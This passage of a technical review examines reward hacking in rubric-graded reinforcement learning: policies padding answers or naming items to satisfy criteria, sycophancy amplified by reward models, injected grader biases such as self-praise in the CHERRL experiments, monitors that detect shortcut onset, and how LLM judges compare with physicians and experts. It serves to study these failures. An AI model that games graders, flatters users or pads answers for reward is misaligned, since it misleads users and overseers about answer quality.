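The correlations show whether the gold score rose with the proxy from checkpoint to checkpoint. Adding relevance to the proxy made the answers slightly longer, from 285 to 305 tokens, yet the gold score rose much more consistently. The earlier fall therefore came at least partly from the content of the added text. Relevance alone didn't raise the gold score, so some length was useful.

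The gold model was also an imperfect measure of quality. When Kim and Seo trained a policy directly on this model, StarlingRM-34B, the policy's score on a set of ordinary language tasks fell from 34.9 to 17.3. The policy trained with their final formula stayed at 34.9.

### Shorter answers with the same loss

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the effect of answer length by cutting the response limit from 8,192 to 4,096 tokens and retraining the medical policy with the same weighted sum of criteria. The average answer shrank by 42%, from about 11,700 to 6,800 characters. The shorter answers scored 27.1 on appropriateness (the physicians' consensus criteria), compared with 26.0 for the longer ones. That difference is well within the variation between runs, and both scores are far below the untrained model's 54.1.

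Policies trained with ProRubric, the paper's grouped and rewritten rubric, wrote answers of about 9,800 characters and scored 36.8. These answers were longer than the shortened policy's but scored nearly ten points higher.

The paper concludes that length is not the cause, but the test covers only part of the range of lengths. The shortened answers, at 6,800 characters, were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, which averaged 3,000. Most of the harm from added length could occur below 6,800 characters, since an answer that fails a criterion because it buries the urgent advice may still fail it after being shortened to that length.

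This need not conflict with the results on reward models, where length explained most of the gain. Singhal and colleagues measured what raised the training grader's score, whereas the shortened run tested what lowered the gold score. The two kinds of grader also respond to length differently. A reward model with a length bias directly gives longer answers higher scores. A summed rubric has no such preference, but each added fact or warning may satisfy another criterion, so the policy adds material and the answer gets longer as a result. A lower length limit leaves less room for additions but doesn't change which ones earn points.

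Edits to finished answers support this account. Adding correct, relevant material that no criterion had requested raised the reward for medical answers by 22.7 points out of 100. It also made the answers 25 points less likely to pass a separate criterion against needless or repeated material. Where the material was added hardly mattered. In 35 medical cases where the researchers could compare similar amounts of material, appending it raised the reward by 41.4 points, and working it into the answer raised the reward by 40.3.

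### Small edits that show what earns reward

In the same paper, the researchers used other edits to reveal the incentive before any training. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts, changed one thing in each, and recorded the average change in reward. They repeated the test with the grouped version of the same criteria and with ProRubric.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria | ProRubric |
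|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, mentioning an item without saying anything useful about it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, or about 2 compared with a paraphrase. If the two effects add up, an answer that loses its key advice and gains an unexplained term scores 6.4 points higher than before.

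The length of the rubric would explain why deletion lowered scores so little. With 30 equally weighted criteria, failing one lowers the score by 3.3 points, however important that criterion is. The average loss was even smaller, perhaps because some answers had already failed the relevant criterion or repeated the advice elsewhere.

Grouping removed the reward for naming an item but didn't increase the penalty for deletion. This may be one reason grouping recovered only a third of the lost appropriateness. Only the ProRubric version, which had failure clauses, heavily penalized a needless test.

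The edits show which changes the reward favors, but a policy may not learn those changes, and their effect on quality can depend on the task. On science tasks, naming an item brought no gain in reward, and 195 of 300 such edits left the reward unchanged, because the criteria required actual derivations. Adding substance still raised the reward by 10.8 points, so the reward gave a science policy an incentive to write more but not to simply name items.

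The writing results are harder to explain. Adding unrequested substance to writing responses raised the reward by 18.9 points and lowered the pass rate on the needless-material criterion by 37.5 points, the largest drop of any domain. Based on these effects, training should have made the writing policies worse, but they improved.

### Flattery and agreement with the user

People may also prefer sycophantic answers, which flatter users or agree with them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression on these features to predict which reply people had preferred.

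The regression predicted the preferred reply in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although any one feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points. People also favored truthful replies. Because nobody varied the features independently, agreeable replies may have been better in some way that the 23 features didn't measure.

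In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues varied how strongly they optimized answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. With more optimization, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also made a less sycophantic grader by adding a user's explicit request for truthful answers to the prompt that the same reward model read. Best-of-n sampling with this grader produced more truthful answers than sampling with the original. Since only the grader's prompt had changed, the original reward model must sometimes have scored less truthful answers above more truthful ones that the starting model could produce.

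A little algebra shows how one reward model can have opposite effects on different kinds of sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) represents the strength of optimization by a number $\beta$. In the idealized policy described earlier, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\tau}$, $\beta$ is $1/\tau$. Let $s$ be 1 for a sycophantic answer and 0 otherwise. The share of sycophantic answers then changes at the rate

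$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[s] = \mathrm{Cov}_\beta(s, r).$$

The share of sycophantic answers grows if they earn more reward on average than the others, and shrinks if they earn less. Suppose 20% of the starting model's answers flatter the user, and each earns 0.5 more than an otherwise identical answer. The share rises to 29% at $\beta = 1$ and 65% at $\beta = 4$. But if those answers also lose 0.8 for being less accurate, more optimization makes them rarer.

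This kind of amplification needs some sycophantic answers to start with. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews mixed evidence on whether they exist before human feedback. Perez and colleagues reported sycophancy in pretrained models, but the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist did not find it in OpenAI's base models. The paper also cites a comparison of 17 models in which alignment training amplified sycophancy.

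### A grader with a known bias

A researcher who builds the bias into the grader knows exactly what the policy is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* does this with a test environment called CHERRL. One judge scores each answer against the rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. A second judge checks only whether the answer has a chosen feature. The training reward is

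$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The bonus $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main experiments. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and both judges used Qwen3.5-27B.

The researchers tested four features: particular words, a polite or warm tone, praise for the answer itself, and a rigid three-part format. The words included "empower" in one run and closings such as "feel free" in another. They trained a separate policy for each feature on each of two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks.

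In this study, onset requires the average gap between the biased and clean scores to reach a threshold and the feature to be common among answers that earn at least 0.99. The researchers smoothed both measures over five steps and tried 12 combinations of thresholds, with gaps of 0.08 to 0.12 and feature frequencies of 15% to 30%. They report the step that the most combinations selected as the onset, and the earliest and latest selected steps as its range.

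Because the bonus is the only difference between the two scores, the gap is half the share of answers with the feature. A gap of 0.08 means 16% of answers have it. The onset marks when the shortcut became common, which may be before the answers got worse, because the definition doesn't require the clean score to fall or even stop rising.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio |
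|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | No divergence | – |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Format | No divergence | – |

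In the six settings that diverged, the biased reward kept rising while the clean score leveled off or fell. The researchers suspect the other two features were too rare in their datasets for the policy to discover within the run.

In the control, training on the clean score alone raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Policies trained with a bonus for particular words scored 44.4, those with a tone bonus 43.2, and those with a self-praise bonus 36.1. The word and tone bonuses therefore eliminated most of the gain from clean training, but only the self-praise bonus made the policy worse than it was before training.

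Another judge didn't always detect the damage. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark where a language model compares answers, the self-praising policy trained on VerInstruct scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the cleanly trained policy. The researchers think the comparison judge may have favored some of the same patterns.

### Why some biases appeared earlier

The odds ratio in the table measures whether a feature tended to appear in good answers early in training. The researchers counted an answer as successful if its clean score exceeded 0.5, and used the first 60 steps. With $B$ for the presence of the feature and $T$ for success,

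$$\text{OR} = \frac{P(B\mid T)\,/\,(1-P(B\mid T))}{P(B\mid \text{not }T)\,/\,(1-P(B\mid \text{not }T))}.$$

If 20% of successful answers and 30% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.25 and 0.43, and their ratio is 0.58. A ratio above 1 means the feature appears more often in successful answers.

Features with lower odds ratios generally had later onsets. A feature that tends to appear in successful answers can spread as training reinforces those answers, but if a feature appears mostly in poor answers, its bonus must first outweigh their lower clean scores.

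Six points are very little evidence for this explanation. The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, and if the two were unrelated, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would occur about 6% of the time. The order is perfect within each dataset, but each has only three runs. For the tone bonus on HealthBench, the measurement period also ended eight steps before the onset, when the policy may already have begun to change.

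The paper says the relationship holds for other bonus sizes, but its results for the two retested settings don't support this:

| Bonus | Format on VerInstruct: odds ratio, onset | Words on HealthBench: odds ratio, onset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.88, step 316 | 0.79, step 133 |
| 0.5 | 0.86, step 301 | 0.91, step 91 |
| 1.0 | 0.95, step 262 | 0.87, step 70 |

At bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the format feature had the higher odds ratio but the later onset, the opposite of the proposed pattern. The same is true at all three bonus sizes if the odds ratio is calculated from only the first 30 steps. Differences of about 0.1 in the odds ratio are evidently too small to predict which bias a policy will learn first. The better evidence for the pattern is that self-praise had low odds ratios and, on both datasets, a late onset.

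How easily the policy can produce a feature probably matters too. When the researchers directly asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the words 100% of the time, the tone 99%, self-praise 95% and the format 66%. After the onset, the format also spread much more slowly than the other features. It took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, whatever the size of the bonus, while the words on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps.

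### Finding a shortcut without the clean score

Ordinary training has no separate clean score, so the researchers tested whether a language-model agent could find the onset without one. They gave it the prompts, rubrics, answers and total rewards from the six runs that diverged, and let it run its own analyses. The best version missed the reported onset by 20 steps on average, and most of its total error came from the gradual format run.

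A simpler monitor that judged each sampled step separately missed three of the six shortcuts, even when it was given the reward. A friendly closing looks suspicious only when it spreads through the whole run. Every run in the test contained a shortcut, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### Injected and natural biases

CHERRL shows that a fixed preference for one feature is enough to make the biased and clean scores diverge. It can also compare features under the same bonus, which is impossible when a natural grader has several biases at once. But it can't show which biases real graders have, how strong they are or when a policy would find them.

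The injected bonus is also very large. At 0.5, it equals half the range of the clean score, and the smallest bonus the researchers tried was 0.3. By comparison, naming an item without analysis gained 0.073 on the same scale in the medical editing test. Reducing the bonus from 1.0 to 0.3 delayed the onset for particular words from step 70 to step 133, so a weaker natural bias might take much longer to appear, or never outweigh the rest of the reward.

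Natural errors also depend more on context than CHERRL's bonus, which applies whenever the feature appears, regardless of the answer's quality. The errors that Mahmoud and colleagues cataloged, such as passing a criterion that an answer only half satisfies, depend on the particular rubric and can't be detected from a stock phrase. Length may also help up to a point and hurt beyond it, as in Kim and Seo's runs, and a constant bonus can't reproduce that pattern.

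The clean judge has its own biases. Two of the researchers scored answers from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. The measured gap is the difference between two scores that both include the clean judge's mistakes, so those mistakes cancel. A policy could therefore exploit a natural bias in that judge during the same run without widening the gap.

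## How well the stand-ins match real experts

Most of the declines reported for medical and scientific answers were measured by comparing one language model's verdicts with another's. A physician or scientist might agree with the training grader on some of the disputed criteria. Several research teams have compared their reference judges with experts, but mostly on answers from models that had not been trained against that grader.

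### Measuring agreement with an expert

Most of these comparisons report macro-F1, also called balanced F1. Let the expert supply the gold judgment, and let $a$, $b$, $o$ and $u$ again be the shares of criteria that both pass, that both fail, that only the grader passes, and that only the expert passes. Then

$$F_{\text{pass}} = \frac{2a}{2a+o+u}, \qquad F_{\text{fail}} = \frac{2b}{2b+o+u}, \qquad \text{macro-F1} = \frac{F_{\text{pass}}+F_{\text{fail}}}{2}.$$

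Macro-F1 is scored from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. It weights passes and fails equally, however common each is. If experts pass 77% of criteria, a grader that passes everything agrees with them 77% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only about 0.44 because it never finds a failure.

The macro-F1 formulas include overclaim and underclaim only as a sum, so the score can't show whether a grader is stricter or more lenient than the experts. A reader needs to know this to judge whether a measured gap is too large or too small.

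### The panel compared with experts

Mahmoud and colleagues compared their graders with pass/fail labels from medical and science experts. They used 100 prompts and about 3,200 labels in each domain.

| Grader | Macro-F1, medicine | Macro-F1, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training grader) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training grader) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (panel) | 79.7 | 79.4 |
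| Gemini 3 Pro (panel) | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (panel) | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The weak grader's agreement with the experts was 4 to 6 points below the unanimous panel's. The strong training grader matched the experts about as well as the panel did, with differences of at most 1.2 points. The graders weren't all scored on exactly the same labels.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often experts would side with the panel in a dispute. When two graders disagree about a pass/fail criterion, the expert must agree with exactly one of them. If the graders disagree on a share $D$ of criteria and the expert sides with the panel in a share $s$ of those disputes, then

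$$A_{\text{panel}} - A_{\text{grader}} = D(2s-1),$$

where $A$ is each one's rate of agreement with the expert. In medicine, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel on 17.1% of criteria. Treating the macro-F1 scores as agreement rates gives a difference of 4.2 points, so experts would side with the panel about 62% of the time. The result for science is also 62%. For GPT-OSS-120B, it is 52% in medicine and 51% in science.

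The estimate is crude, because macro-F1 isn't an agreement rate and the disagreement rates come from different answers. It still suggests that the panel's rejections are better evidence of grading errors in the runs with the weak grader. If experts upheld 62% of those rejections, they would confirm about 40 percentage points of the 65% exploitation rate late in the medical run, and they might also reject some credits that the panel accepted. In the runs with the strong grader, the panel rejected 15% to 28% of new credits, and these labels give little reason to expect experts to agree with those rejections.

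The experts had labeled answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo, using different prompts and rubrics from those in the experiment. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the panel with these labels tests its general competence as a grader, not its accuracy on the experiment's answers. The comparison included none of the much longer answers that training produced.

### Whether a unanimous vote is cautious

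Mahmoud and colleagues argue that their exploitation rates are lower bounds because the vote had to be unanimous. Requiring unanimity makes the rates lower than a majority vote would, but they could still be higher than the rates experts would give.

Suppose the training grader gives 100 new credits and the panel unanimously rejects 40. If experts uphold 24 of those rejections and also reject 10 credits that the panel let stand, the experts' rejection rate is 34%, so the panel's 40% is too high even though its votes were unanimous. The panel's rate is a lower bound on the experts' rate only if the panel wrongly rejects no more credits than it wrongly lets stand.

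Requiring a unanimous vote to reject would remove most wrongful rejections if the panel members made independent mistakes. Three judges who each wrongly failed 20% of good answers would all fail the same good answer less than 1% of the time. But on answers from the untrained policy, each member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. Judges that agree so often probably share many mistakes, which a unanimous vote doesn't remove.

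In a study by Goel and colleagues, machine-learning experts and three model judges (GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) marked rubric items for research plans from the trained policy and the starting model. Each judge failed 89% to 98% of the items that most experts failed, but passed only 22% to 49% of the items that most experts passed.

The published rates imply that the experts passed about 84% of the items in the trained policy's plans, while a majority of the judges passed about 30%. If all three judges marked the same items, the rates also imply that they unanimously rejected at least 26% of the items the experts accepted. They also unanimously rejected at least 35% of all items, which is at least twice the roughly 16% that the experts rejected.

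Goel and colleagues think the experts and judges treated partly satisfied items differently. The experts often passed an item if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. Partial credit was also the most common reason for the disputes Mahmoud and colleagues cataloged, so lenient experts might have restored some of those credits.

This shows that unanimity alone can't make an estimate conservative. It doesn't prove that Mahmoud and colleagues' rates are too high, because the judges of research plans matched the experts much less well (macro-F1 of about 0.44) than the medical and science panel did (about 0.80). Mahmoud and colleagues could test their claim more directly by using the labels they already have to report how often experts passed a criterion that all three panel members failed.

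### How often physicians agree

Experts also disagree with one another. HealthBench includes 60,896 physician verdicts on 29,511 cases, each made up of a conversation, an answer and one of the consensus criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that physicians split on 22.5% of these cases, most of which had two graders. They also cite HealthBench's own validation, in which GPT-4.1, the benchmark's grader, reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against physicians. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75% both between physicians and between the model and physicians.

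*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* ran its main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on the same cases. The judge's balanced F1 was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It matched physicians on emergency referrals, where both scored 0.65, but did much worse on the criteria for complex responses, scoring 0.45 to their 0.57.

GPT-4.1 scores higher than the average physician, but this doesn't make it a better judge of medicine. Suppose each physician disagrees with the profession's consensus on a random 20% of criteria. Two physicians then agree 68% of the time, while a grader that always gives the consensus verdict agrees with each of them 80% of the time. A grader can therefore match physicians better than they match one another and still make mistakes that a group of physicians would catch.

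*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, tested English-language graders on 52 of the original benchmark's cases and found that they agreed with physicians less than physicians agreed with one another (0.667 to 0.674, versus 0.728). On the Japanese material, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of items with identical wording.

Replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians would remove little of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The other 81.8% depended on the particular case or was unexplained. Missing context or ambiguous wording made the odds of a split about 2.5 times as high, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. A prompt such as "My baby has a fever", which gives neither an age nor a temperature, may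 therefore be especially hard to grade consistently.

Physicians also disagreed most on borderline answers. This is partly because the researchers used the same votes to measure both disagreement and an answer's quality. The pattern was weaker but still present when they left out the vote being predicted. Answer length didn't significantly predict disagreement, although these answers didn't come from policies trained to satisfy long rubrics.

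### What an inaccurate judge does to a measured decline

A judge can disagree with experts often and still detect a real decline. Let $p$ be the share of criteria that experts would pass. If the judge passes a share $t$ of those criteria and a share $f$ of the ones experts would fail, its score is $tp + f(1-p)$. When training changes $p$ by $\Delta p$, the judge's score changes by

$$(t-f)\,\Delta p.$$

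With $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.2$, a true fall of 28 points appears as a fall of about 17. Fixed error rates therefore make a decline look smaller than it is. The judge can show a decline that experts would not see only if its error rates change as the answers change.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's imperfect agreement with physicians isn't enough to dismiss the fall in appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0 in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. It would be a more serious problem if the judge became stricter than physicians as answers got longer. The paper notes that comparisons between training methods should hold because every method faced the same judge, but this is true only if the judge makes similar errors on each method's answers. The physicians' labels can't show whether it does, because they come from 2025, before these policies existed.

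Goel and colleagues' data provide a limited test of how well the judges match experts. By majority vote, the experts' pass rate on rubric items was about 5.6 points higher for the trained policy than for the starting model, and the judges' pass rate was about 4.6 points higher. The judges were far stricter than the experts on both sets of plans, but they measured a similar improvement.

Some of this match is coincidental. If the judges' error rates had stayed the same as on the starting model's plans, they would have measured a gain of less than 2 points. The rest of the measured gain came from the judges passing 34.9% of the items that experts accepted, up from 31.6%. The trained plans also came from step 100, before the training grader and Claude diverged, so they can't show whether the judges' error rates stayed stable afterwards.

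### Experts who judged a trained policy

Goel and colleagues' study is still the most direct evidence here of what experts thought of a policy trained on rubrics. Three experts compared the trained policy's plan with the starting model's for each of the 100 research goals. They were allowed 45 minutes per comparison, for a total of 225 hours. On average, they rated the trained policy's plans 7.89 out of 10 and the starting model's 7.31. When all three agreed on the better plan, they chose the trained policy's 31 times and the starting model's twice. They found the trained policy's plans sounder but slightly less clear to carry out. They judged only the step-100 checkpoint, once, at the end of the project.

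The study also raises doubts about whether Claude can substitute for the experts. The researchers asked the same three models which plan they preferred overall, without the goal-specific rubrics.

| Judge | Agreement with the expert majority | Chance-corrected agreement (κ) | Preference for the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 75.3% | 0.44 | 62.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 | 80.0% |
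| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 0.08 | 51.8% |

The last column comes from the models' wider evaluation on machine-learning goals, so it isn't directly comparable with the experts' 70%. Even so, Claude's ratings showed almost no overall difference where the experts saw a clear improvement. The researchers used Claude's rubric scores to choose the checkpoint, but Claude also agreed little with experts on rubric items (κ = 0.13 for the trained policy's plans).

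Claude agreed with the experts on feasibility 73.3% of the time, the highest rate of the three judges. Its finding of unnecessary cost and effort is therefore more credible than its overall rating of the plans.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that tests whether a model follows complex instructions. Human experts wrote all 1,645 of its prompts and rubrics. The researchers also trained a grader on human verdicts and used it to train Llama 4 Maverick. Their main result is a gain of 6.7 percentage points on the benchmark, as graded by another language model, o3-mini, using the experts' rubrics. This measures how well the finished model met the experts' criteria. It does not show whether the experts would have given the same verdicts or how agreement changed during training.

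Small errors in grading single criteria can become large disagreements about whole answers, because an answer counts as successful only if o3-mini passes every criterion, and a typical prompt has seven or eight. If o3-mini wrongly failed 5% of criteria at random, only about two-thirds of a flawless model's answers would count as successful.

Using experts doesn't remove every problem, since the time-limited evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. Goel and colleagues gave their experts 45 minutes for each comparison. The extra time gave the experts a better chance to find mistakes, but it is also why the researchers ran the study only once.

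### The missing labels across checkpoints

None of these studies reports having domain experts grade successive checkpoints of a policy trained with rubric rewards. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* names human studies as a next step. In the CHERRL experiments, the paper's own researchers scored answers from different training steps. The size and timing of the declines under rubric rewards were therefore measured against models' judgments, even when physicians wrote the criteria.

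Experts can grade on the necessary scale. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, two separate groups, one of 90 physicians and one of 45, each graded 23 model runs on 250 cases, with up to 30 rubric decisions per answer. The same amount of grading spread over checkpoints of a single policy would produce a detailed curve of agreement against reward.

A smaller study could focus on the disputed criteria. Experts who don't know which checkpoint wrote each answer could review 400 credits that the panel rejected, 200 from early in training and 200 from late. If they upheld about 62% of the rejections at each stage, the difference between the two rates would have a standard error of about 5 points, so the study could detect a shift of roughly 10 points. It would need somewhat more labels if many came from the same prompts. The experts would also have to review some criteria that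 both graders passed, because reviewing only disputes would miss mistakes that the graders share.
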